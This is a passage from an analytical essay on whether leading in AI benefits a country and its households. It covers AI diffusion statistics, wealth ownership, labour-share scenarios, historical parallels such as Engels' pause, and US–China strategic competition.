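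*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft estimates AI use in 147 economies. Microsoft starts with telemetry, the anonymous usage data that software sends back to its maker, then adjusts for access to devices and for use on mobile phones. The raw data come from more than a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), so the estimates are likely to be least accurate where few people use Windows or where phones have largely replaced computers.

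Where Microsoft has too little data on a country, it uses the regional average. As a result, several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical figures, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Microsoft also sells AI products, and AP's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes its vested interest in adoption. However, that interest gives Microsoft no obvious reason to rank its own country 21st.

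A more serious limitation is that the figures show how many people use AI but not how much they gain from it. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* reports that someone who tries one of the 19 tools Microsoft tracks counts the same as someone who uses it every day. If 60 percent of people in one country use AI and each user saves ten minutes a month, the country saves ten hours a month for every 100 people. If only 30 percent use AI in another country but each user saves five hours a month, that country saves 150 hours for every 100 people, or 15 times as much.

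The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the Emirates gain more from AI than the United States does, but much better evidence that people can use AI widely in a country that doesn't lead in building it. Misra and colleagues find that a country's use of AI correlates strongly with its GDP. In what Microsoft calls the Global South, 16.2 percent of working-age people used AI in the second quarter, compared with 28.8 percent in the Global North. Only about two-thirds of people in the South have internet access, and fewer than half have basic digital skills. Having a leading AI company would not remove either obstacle.

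A rough calculation suggests that wider use could be worth as much to a country as leading. In the earlier example, the leading country received 22.5 in users' surplus and gained 8 from leading. If users' surplus rises in proportion to the number of users, the country could gain another 8 by having 36 percent more users. For the United States, that would mean going from 33 percent of working-age people to about 45 percent, a share that Ireland, France and Norway have already passed. New users would probably gain less than existing ones, so the increase needed might be larger. A country could both lead and spread AI, but a government that treats leading as the main source of national gain may be neglecting larger gains from wider use.

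### Firms and factories

Ding's theory is about production, so AI use by companies tests it better than the number of people who use chatbots. The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share answering yes to the same question rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. That is quick growth, but nearly four-fifths of firms still reported no use. The share of firms can understate how much of the economy uses AI, because a small shop counts as much as a large employer.

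Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent.

One explanation is that the companies haven't yet changed their work enough for AI to help much, as in the early electric factories. Poor training is part of the problem, even in countries that use AI heavily. In Ireland, third in Microsoft's ranking, 63 percent of workers used AI tools at work but only 40 percent said they had received enough training or guidance, according to TechCentral.ie.

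Another explanation is that AI helps but competition passes the benefit on to customers. That would fit Nordhaus's estimate of how little of the benefit companies keep. Earnings are therefore a poor measure of the national gain, and McKinsey's result can't show which explanation is right.

AI has spread furthest in software, which has the same measurement problem. Developers made 380 million code uploads to the hosting service GitHub in the first quarter of 2026, 78 percent more than a year earlier, according to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Uploads of changes made with AI agents grew even faster. An upload may contain a valuable product, a small correction or code that nobody will use, so output could have grown by much less.

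Comparing the United States with China is harder still. Microsoft put AI use at 26.3 percent in the United States and 15.4 percent in China in a 2025 edition of its figures, and at 31.3 percent and 16.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026. By these figures, the United States is well ahead and its lead is growing.

There are good reasons to doubt that. Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, as Our World in Data notes, and its measure leaves out some newer AI services. Microsoft plans to widen the measure in its next edition and expects this to raise the Chinese figure in particular, according to ETN. The official count from the China Internet Network Information Center is much higher, at 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. Microsoft's figure of 16.4 percent would mean only about 160 million. The official count includes people outside Microsoft's age range, but that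 explains at most a small part of the difference.

China appears to be ahead in factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots there in 2024, more than half of the world total and over eight times the American number. China's manufacturing output is less than twice America's, so the size of the sector explains only part of the difference. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little or no AI, but factories that already have robots, sensors and engineers to maintain them should find AI easier to adopt.

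China's government has also made adoption a goal. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027. The target is not evidence of actual use, and officials who have to meet it may count very shallow use as success. Still, the plan weakens one of Ding's reasons for favouring the United States, which was that China concentrated too much on dominating leading sectors.

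### When users need a lead

Ding's theory assumes that follower countries can get the technology. South Korea, one of the fastest risers in Microsoft's ranking, shows both the benefit of using foreign models and the dependence it creates. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* attributes the rise to government policy, a craze for AI-generated images in the style of a Japanese animation studio, and better Korean in OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 scored 16 on South Korea's college entrance test, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Most of what South Koreans gained didn't require their country to lead in AI, but it did depend on an American company's progress.

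An American company decided how good its model's Korean would be, though, and the American government could restrict what Koreans may buy. A follower can only count on the gains from wide use if the leader keeps selling or another supplier offers something nearly as good. DeepSeek is one such supplier. AP reports that use of its free models surged in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited. Since the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, losing access to American models would set most countries back by months, provided they had enough chips to run the alternative. A substitute can also have drawbacks. Microsoft's chief data scientist for the research told AP that DeepSeek answers some political questions very differently from American models.

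Access matters more if AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies, because a seven-month lead that would hardly matter over decades is important over two years. Microsoft calls AI the fastest-adopted technology in history, with more than 1.2 billion users in under three years, according to Campus Technology. If AI spread ten times as fast in the earlier example, the leader would need two years to spread it through its economy and the follower 18 months. The follower would still start seven months late, so the leader would finish a month earlier and stay ahead throughout, even though the follower would still be the faster adopter by the same ratio.

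So far, people have been quick to try AI tools. The evidence on earnings suggests that reorganising companies is slower, and Ding's argument depends on that reorganisation.

The argument would also be weaker if AI could do the engineers' work. Microsoft reports that people who are not developers now write software by describing what they want in ordinary language. If a model can redesign a company's processes with little human help, a country with few engineers could adopt AI almost as fast as one with many. Model quality and early access to the newest model would then matter more. That would increase the gain from leading if the leader kept its best models at home, but it would also help any follower that could buy them.

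An AI company can have early access to a model without the rest of its country having it. While an American AI company keeps a new model in-house, a manufacturer in Ohio has no more access to it than one in Germany. Most American firms benefit from the lead only when the company releases the model, and if it sells the model worldwide from the start, their foreign competitors can begin using it at the same time.

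## How national gains reach households, or fail to

Even when leading in AI raises a country's income, the typical household may see little of the increase. Extra income reaches households through wages, payments to the owners of companies, taxes that fund public services, and lower prices.

Wages can spread a gain widely, since most adults work or live with someone who does, but only if AI raises the demand for their work. Profits spread only as widely as share ownership. How widely taxes spread a gain depends on which income the government can tax and how it spends the revenue. If sellers compete, lower prices help everyone who buys the product, but households that spend a larger share of their budget on it benefit more. Suppose AI cuts the price of legal, financial and medical services by a fifth. A household that spends 10 percent of its budget on them saves 2 percent, while one that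 spends mostly on rent and food, and only 3 percent on these services, saves 0.6 percent.

The gain from leading in AI arrives mainly as profits, as the earlier national account showed. Leading also raises the pay of AI researchers and some others, but they are a small part of the workforce. How widely the gain spreads therefore depends mostly on who owns the AI companies and how much tax those companies pay.

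### Who owns American companies

In the first quarter of 2026, the middle group of American households (those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth) owned 11.6 percent of the shares and mutual funds held by households, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The Federal Reserve's series for the poorer half shows that they owned 1.1 percent, which leaves about 87 percent for the richest tenth. In late 2025, the richest 1 percent alone owned about half, which is what remains after subtracting the other groups' holdings, including the Federal Reserve's figure of 37.2 percent for the next richest 9 percent. The middle group's portion was 17.2 percent in 1989 and peaked at 21.2 percent in 2002, but has changed little since 2018.

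The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes how these figures combine quarterly national balance sheets with a detailed household survey conducted every three years. Statisticians estimate the quarters between surveys, so the latest figures are partly forecasts. The Federal Reserve notes that the figures cover private as well as listed corporations. They should therefore include stakes in AI start-ups.

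Pensions spread ownership more widely. The richest 1 percent hold about 12 percent of the money in defined-contribution pensions, the workplace accounts whose value depends on their investments. That figure combines two Federal Reserve series, one for the richest 0.1 percent and *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026) for the rest of the top 1 percent.

Suppose that leading in AI adds an average of $1,000 a year to household income, all of it from shares outside pensions. Given the ownership figures above, households in the richest tenth get about $8,700 each, those in the next 40 percent get $290, and those in the poorer half get $22. The median household, at the boundary between the last two groups, gets between $22 and $290. If all incomes rose by the same proportion instead, it would get about $700, because median household income in the United States is about 70 percent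 of the average.

Taxes change the result considerably. In the earlier example with a 20 percent tax on profits, leading brought in 8.4 units, of which 6.4 went to domestic shareholders and 2 to the government. The richest tenth of households would get 5.6 of the shareholders' gains and everyone else 0.8. If the government spent its 2 units equally on everyone, the other nine-tenths would receive another 1.8, bringing their total to 2.6 of the 8.4 units. More than two-thirds of that 2.6 would have come through the tax system.

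The richest Americans have gained from owning shares during the AI boom. The top 0.1 percent held $13.3 trillion in shares in early 2026, up from $11.3 trillion a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that the top 1 percent's share of all wealth has reached its highest level since the Second World War, mainly because share prices rose. Not all of that rise is due to AI, and a crash would reverse some of it.

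### Wages and the supply of capital

The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for how AI might affect the labour share in the United States by 2030, without assigning them probabilities. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper.

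In the model, the economy consists of many tasks, and workers or machines do each one, whichever is cheaper. AI takes over some tasks in cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, and helps people do others faster. Workers who lose their jobs look for new ones, mostly in occupations that AI does not affect directly, such as construction.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
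|---|---|---|---|
| Output, percent above the path without AI | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Total income from work, percent above that path | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Total income from capital, percent above that path | 3.1 | 18.9 | 81.4 |
| Labour share, percent (60.0 without AI) | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Unemployment rate, percent (3.8 without AI) | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

Output rises four times as much in the extreme scenario as in the substantial one, yet workers as a group gain less. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs end up 34 percent higher because the economy still needs people to do them. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government could fully compensate cognitive workers with transfers worth about 9 percent of output, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. They know of no precedent for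 transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

The results depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres and machines. If capital is slow to add, its owners can charge more for what exists. If investors can keep adding it at the same cost, competition holds down the return and more of the gain goes to wages. In the extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9 percent lower than without AI if capital is hard to add, and 30 percent higher if it is very easy to add. Korinek and colleagues had no measurement to show which case is more realistic, and chose a value in between that raises the average wage by about 10 percent.

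The high wages in other jobs also depend on machines not taking those jobs. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is partly why it stops at 2030.

### Engels' pause

Britain led the Industrial Revolution, and for decades its workers gained little from it. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) called this period *Engels' Pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. Output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose only 12 percent. The rate of profit doubled between 1800 and 1840. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent.

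Over the whole 120 years, output per worker rose about 2.8 times and real wages 2.5 times. Workers eventually received most of their share of the gains, but those who started work in 1790 died before that happened.

Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital, which also occurs in the scenarios where wages do badly. New machines and factories raised the demand for capital faster than savers could supply it, so profits rose. Capitalists reinvested those profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to grow in line with productivity.

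Other historians doubt that the pause was so marked, or explain it differently. Gregory Clark's estimates show real wages rising faster, largely because he measures prices differently. The wars with France made food expensive, and the Corn Laws then kept out cheap foreign grain until 1846. England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, which would have held wages down in any case. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) put more weight on who held power and what kind of technology was introduced. Early textile machines replaced skilled workers such as hand-loom weavers, while the law restricted trade unions. Wages grew later, when railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work and workers gained the vote and the right to organise.

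The evidence from Britain fits both explanations, but they have different implications for AI. If Allen is right, the current boom in data centres will help raise wages, and any pause in their growth could be much shorter than Britain's. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, more investment alone won't raise wages, which depend on what companies build and how well workers can bargain.

The pause shows that a country can lead a technological revolution for two generations before most of its people gain much. It doesn't show that leading was bad for British workers. Britain had so many more people to feed that workers' wages might have fallen if industry had grown up elsewhere.

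### What AI has done to jobs so far

The strongest evidence that AI is already hurting some workers concerns the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, even when comparing workers within the same firm. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI mostly does the work itself rather than helping a person do it. In an August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement but put the gap for young workers at 19 percent.

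Remote work is a rival explanation, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, and beginners are harder to train from a distance. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that software engineers received about a fifth more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates. Employers who have noticed this may prefer experienced applicants regardless of what AI can do. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a similar pattern when they left out jobs that people can do remotely, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology could also explain part of the fall.

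Evidence on the whole labour market is more reassuring. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than a percent or two. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time, but very little of that showed up in their pay. Georgieva, the head of the IMF, also sees no apparent effect on the job market so far, but in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) she cites IMF research finding that employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 10 percent in Asia and the Pacific.

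These findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so their employment could fall sharply without much effect on the total. Companies also find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, so the first losses would fall on people who are not hired. If Denmark's records mainly cover people already in work, they would omit some of these losses.

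Higher-paid workers are getting more use out of AI. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, matched conversations with Anthropic's Claude to occupations in over 100 countries. Their index is zero if the gains from AI use are spread across pay levels in proportion to employment, and positive if better-paid occupations gain disproportionately. It is 0.49 for the United States and 0.98 for Tanzania, where nearly all the gains are in professional jobs. The index is falling in many countries as AI use spreads beyond programming.

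Fan and Nguyen estimate the labour cost of the time AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year, with a range of $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The figure shows where the savings arise, but not whether workers or employers keep them. The Danish results suggest that most of the savings have gone to employers or customers so far.

High earners' spending could also help people who don't use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Georgieva made this argument at Davos in January. The IMF's annual report gives it some support. According to Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026), people with AI skills earn more, and so do restaurant staff and others who serve them, but middle-skilled workers in jobs exposed to automation are left out. Regions with more AI-related jobs have not had faster job growth overall.

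### The IMF's scenarios to 2030

Several news outlets reported in 2026 that the IMF had modelled AI's effects to 2030 and found that economies would grow while most people gained little or lost (for example, Logos Press' *IMF names the main problem with AI*). bb.lv's *Капитал побеждает труд* (2026) goes further and claims that people get poorer in both of the IMF's scenarios, but it correctly traces those scenarios to the December 2025 workshop.

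The original source, an IMF note by Barhoumi and colleagues, describes a discussion of two scenarios among about 50 IMF staff and outside experts, not a model forecast. In both scenarios, AI could do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In one, regulation, public resistance and skill shortages slowed its spread, while in the other it spread quickly through the whole economy. Participants expected capital owners to take a large share of the gains. They also thought older workers would keep their jobs more easily in the slow scenario, thanks to licences, unions and political influence. The note is useful as a list of informed people's concerns, but it can't show how likely those outcomes are or how large the losses would be.

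Another IMF paper, *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), does use a formal model, and finds that a shift of income towards capital would favour older households with savings over younger ones that live on their wages. Young workers also seem to be losing jobs first, so they would be hurt twice, through lost wages and through owning little capital.

### The intelligence curse

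So far the argument has taken for granted that governments want their people to share in the gains. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) question this in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor populations and repressive governments. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people largely because they need their work and the taxes on it.
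2. States that live on income from natural resources need their citizens less, so they invest less in them.
3. AI that can do most work would provide income that needs few workers, much as oil does.
4. Those who control AI would therefore lose much of their reason to invest in people, and people would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

The first step is partly true. States built mass schooling and public health systems in part because they needed capable workers and soldiers. But rich democracies also spend a great deal on retired people, who produce little taxable income, because retirees vote and younger voters expect to be old one day.

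Researchers disagree about the second step. Michael Ross (2012) argues in *The Oil Curse* that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource income to make them less democratic.

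Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It had parliamentary government from 1884 and universal suffrage from 1913, long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. The state taxes oil profits at 78 percent and puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad. Governments aim to spend only the fund's expected real return, about 3 percent of its value a year. Public services have remained among the best in the world. Norway's experience suggests that institutions matter more than the source of a state's income, at least if they are strong before the money arrives.

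But Norway is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because oil replaced none of the work that Norwegians did in hospitals, schools and shops. The state still needed its people and taxed their wages. In the third step, AI would reduce the need for workers throughout the economy, so they could no longer put pressure on a government by going on strike. No country has yet tested democratic institutions under those conditions.

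The third step also requires far more automation than even the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which workers still earn 45 percent of national income in 2030. Total pay in that scenario is about what it would have been without AI, so a government would still depend on taxes on pay for much of its revenue.

Elections would still give citizens power after that, since a vote doesn't depend on having a job. The fourth step is most plausible if the owners of AI can also weaken elections, for example by financing parties, controlling what people read or replacing the officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. The argument is therefore a good reason to protect institutions before AI income becomes large, but not to expect established democracies to stop serving their people soon.

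### American and Chinese channels

In the United States, rich households gain much more from owning assets than everyone else does. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from taxes on work rather than on dividends and capital gains. At the IMF's annual meetings in October, Georgieva warned that AI could shift the economy towards capital and threaten both jobs and tax revenue, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026).

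China's tax system depends less on wages than the American system does. Excluding social insurance contributions, personal income tax provides less than a tenth of China's tax revenue, while value-added tax provides more than a third. A tax on sales raises money whether people or machines made the product. A fall in labour's share of income would therefore do less direct damage to government revenue in China than in the United States.

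Chinese households may still get a smaller share of the gain. Household consumption is only about 40 percent of China's output, compared with about two-thirds in the United States, because more of the income goes into investment. Most household wealth is in housing, so few families own much of the companies that profit from AI. The state owns large parts of industry and could spend the profits on pensions or health care, but leading AI developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are private. Chinese households will probably benefit most through lower prices, since competition between those developers keeps AI cheap.

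The American and Chinese governments also face different political pressures. American voters can remove a government that lets a few people take the gains. Chinese citizens don't have that power, but their government has its own reasons to prevent unemployment and unrest.

### What leading adds to these problems

Most of the harm to workers comes from using AI rather than from leading in it. If a French company replaces its translators with software, the translators lose their jobs whether the software is French or American. The model of Korinek and colleagues does not account for which country leads, and a follower that adopted AI just as fast could see the same fall in the labour share. Giving up the lead would not protect workers unless it also slowed AI adoption at home.

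Leading in AI does help a government pay for the adjustment. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the loss of tax revenue from wages would be most serious for countries that consume AI services but don't produce them. They would collect less tax from their own workers, while much of the profit would arise abroad.

As a rough calculation, suppose national income is 100, with 60 from work and 40 from capital, and the government taxes work at 30 percent and capital at 15 percent. It collects 24. In the extreme scenario, income from work stays at about 60 while income from capital rises to about 73, and the leading country's revenue rises to about 29. In a follower country where foreigners own half of the extra capital income and pay no tax on it, revenue would rise to about 26.5. Both governments would collect more than before, but they would have more unemployed people to support because unemployment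 would have tripled.

Leading in AI also concentrates very large profits in a few companies, which can use them to influence politics, and it exposes the country to a crash. In two years, the share of investment-grade bonds issued by the largest data-centre companies has risen from less than 1 percent to 10 percent, according to Georgieva. She warns that a fall in the market could spread through companies that invest in each other and buy each other's services. Foreign investors would share the losses, but American workers and borrowers could suffer even if they owned no shares.

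### Ways to spread the gains

If most of the gain from leading comes as profit, a government can spread it by taxing profits or by giving more people a claim on them. Barhoumi and colleagues prefer taxes on *economic rents*, the profits above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, because taxing them does little to discourage investment. They advise against a simple tax on robots and think higher corporate taxes would only partly replace lost revenue, since companies can move profits abroad. They propose instead taxing individuals more on income from capital, with safeguards against avoidance. They expect pressure for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, if most people can no longer earn a living.

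Che and colleagues find that redistribution involves a trade-off between equality and efficiency, which depends on a country's public finances and the age of its population. A tax that reduced investment in data centres and machines could also hold down wages, if wages depend on capital as much as Allen's account and the 2030 scenarios suggest.

Giving people shares avoids some of this. Under a 2025 law, the American government is putting $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. The accounts opened to contributions in July 2026, and the money goes into funds that hold mainly American shares. With roughly 3.6 million annual births, this costs about $3.6 billion a year, while the shareholdings of the richest 0.1 percent grew by about $2 trillion in one year. The accounts will give many families their first shares, but they are far too small to change who gets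 most of the profits.

A public fund that owned shares and paid out the income equally to everyone could do more. If it acquired a tenth of the shares that American households now hold, taking the same fraction from every group, the poorer half of households would receive about 6 percent of all income from those shares instead of 1 percent. The richest tenth would still receive about 80 percent. Alaska has paid a yearly dividend from its oil fund to nearly all residents since 1982, so the method is practical. But buying the shares at market prices would be expensive, and taking them without compensation would frighten investors.

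A country doesn't need to lead in AI to use this method. Norway's fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, including large holdings in American technology companies. Norwegians therefore receive part of the profits from American AI through their public finances, and claims on those profits are spread much more equally among Norwegians than among Americans.

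## What a lead is worth for security and bargaining power

The profits from leading in AI go mostly to shareholders, but protection from a hostile power covers everyone. If a lead stops a rival from dominating the United States, an American with no savings benefits as much as the richest shareholder, and the government doesn't have to tax anyone to spread the gain. So a lead could be worth having even if it added nothing to the typical household's income.

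### The case for putting the lead first

The case for leading in AI rests on three claims: a lead keeps a country from being dominated by a rival, control of models and chips gives it bargaining power, and being ahead gives it time to make AI safe. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a seven-month lead might be too short to win a war but long enough to test a new model properly.

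Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. One of his examples of what a technological lead can do was the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to work on safety, while a country only a month or two ahead could not.

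The White House adopted the goal in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The plan aims to remove rules that slow AI companies down, sell American AI to allies and keep advanced chips from rivals. In September 2026 President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue with China as a way to manage shared risks while the two countries kept competing.

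In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for both a lead and slower AI development at the frontier. He has long supported chip export controls, which lengthen the lead. Trump treats the lead as a reason to avoid guardrails, while Amodei thinks it makes them feasible.

All of them worry about a loss that might be permanent. A country can recover from a recession, or change its tax laws if too few people share in the gains from AI, but a people under foreign domination and constant AI surveillance might never get a chance to free itself. A treaty would not protect them, since nobody could force the winner to keep it. On this view, even a small cut in the chance of domination is worth a great deal of money. A government also cannot wait for proof that AI gives a decisive advantage, because the proof might come only when a rival already had one.

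### When a rival's gain matters

Chinese leaders can reason the same way about American AI, and the two countries can't both be ahead. Suppose each cares only about the gap between them. If American AI scores 10 and Chinese AI scores 7, the gap is worth 3 to the United States and −3 to China, which adds up to zero. If the American score rises to 15, the values become 8 and −8, which still add up to zero. If each country then spends 4 on racing and the gap doesn't change, the two together are 8 worse off.

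An advantage that consists only in being ahead therefore adds nothing to the world's total benefit. AI can also cure diseases and raise incomes, which does add to it. Who leads could also matter to the rest of the world, if one country would use its power much worse than the other. But those benefits come from what AI does or how a country behaves, not from the lead itself.

Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that states care about *relative gains*, what they gain compared with their rivals, and so judge an agreement partly by what their partners get from it. If a state gains *V* and its partner gains *W*, the agreement is worth *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*) to the state, where *k* measures how much it minds falling behind. Suppose an agreement gives state A 5 and state B 9. If *k* is 0.5, the agreement is worth 3 to A, so A signs. If *k* is 2, it is worth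 −3 and A refuses, even though signing would leave it 5 better off in absolute terms. Grieco expected *k* to be higher between enemies than between allies.

Duncan Snidal (1991) showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that this concern matters most when there are only two states. Suppose a state cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all the others, and an agreement gives two such states 5 each. If they are the only two states, neither gets ahead, so neither has a reason to sign. If there are five states, the other four gain 1.25 on average from each partner's point of view, so each partner gets 3.75 ahead. This helps explain why American allies can cooperate with the United States on AI without much worry, but it is less reassuring about China, because the United States and China are close to being the only two states at the frontier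 of AI.

Robert Powell (1991) argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that a state should mind a rival's gain because the rival might use it to attack. That risk depends on how much the rival would lose by fighting. Suppose two states each hold half of something worth 100, and a lead in AI would give one of them a 60 percent chance of taking everything by force. Attacking is worth 60 minus the leader's losses from the war, while peace is worth 50. The leader attacks only if those losses are below 10. If they are higher, the other state can let its rival get ahead without becoming less safe.

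War between nuclear powers would do both sides far more harm than good, so Powell's argument suggests that the United States and China can risk some cooperation even if one gains more from it. AI could change that by letting a country strike first with less fear of retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how AI might locate nuclear submarines and missiles, or direct very fast attacks on the systems that command them. But a lead that large would also endanger the country that held it, since its rival would have a reason to attack before losing its deterrent.

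Whether the leader keeps its advantage also depends on the terms of an agreement. If both countries agree to test their models in the same way, the gap between them need not change. If they agree to cap capability at a fixed level, the follower catches up. If both halve their speed, the leader keeps the same advantage in capability, and a follower seven months behind will need 14 months to reach the leader's present level. A leader that fears relative losses should therefore prefer shared testing or a proportional slowdown to a cap, while a follower may prefer the cap.

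### Whether winning would be decisive

The fear of domination is greatest if AI can give one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Nick Bostrom defined as an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be enough. In their hypothetical example, a country with AI at capability level 30 might dominate a country at level 15 but not one that was only a step behind. They also cite work on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that military strength will still depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which require factories as well as software.

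Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a seven-month lead would be worth about six years of ordinary progress, compared with the coalition's lead of 20 or 30 years in the Gulf War. For seven months to be worth even 20 years, progress would have to be about 34 times as fast as normal. The leader would also have to build and deploy its new weapons before the follower caught up.

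Spies could shorten the lead further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would keep out a well-resourced state that made theft a top priority. The usual estimate is that AI companies are at level two or three. A rival that stole the best model's weights would catch up at once if it had the chips and skill to use the model.

The main reply is that AI could speed up AI research enough to turn a short lead into a long one, through the same feedback that might compound an economic lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that very fast progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that can't control its AI can't use it to dominate others. They admit that none of their arguments is conclusive.

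In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's model, a small change in the value of winning can determine whether racing is the better choice. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country and racing alone is worth 4. They lower the 4 to 3 because winning may not be decisive, so racing no longer beats restraint against a rival that holds back. But a country still gets 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival does, so if racing alone were worth 3.1, racing would again be the better choice whatever the rival did. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and the reduction from 4 to 3 is a judgement rather than a measurement.

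Beliefs about a decisive advantage also affect how officials would act in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would favour whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

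A lead can improve security even if it isn't decisive, most clearly in defence against cyberattacks. Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to a small group of American organisations to help them strengthen their security. The EU got access about two months later, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). During those months the American organisations could find and repair flaws that others didn't yet have the tools to find. The leader can share this advantage while giving up little, and often should, since its allies use much of the same software.

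### Riding out the race

A country may be able to get much of this protection without leading. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it with the ability to retaliate. Once both superpowers had submarines that a surprise attack couldn't destroy, neither had to strike first for fear of losing all its weapons.

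Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy needs no agreement with China, unlike the approach in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which combines resilience with mutual restraint.

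Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an economic argument for resilience. He describes competition in AI as a marathon in which countries accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. If one country gains 30 from AI and loses 12 to such costs, while another gains 26 and loses 4, the second is ahead by 22 to 18 despite having weaker AI. (The numbers are invented.)

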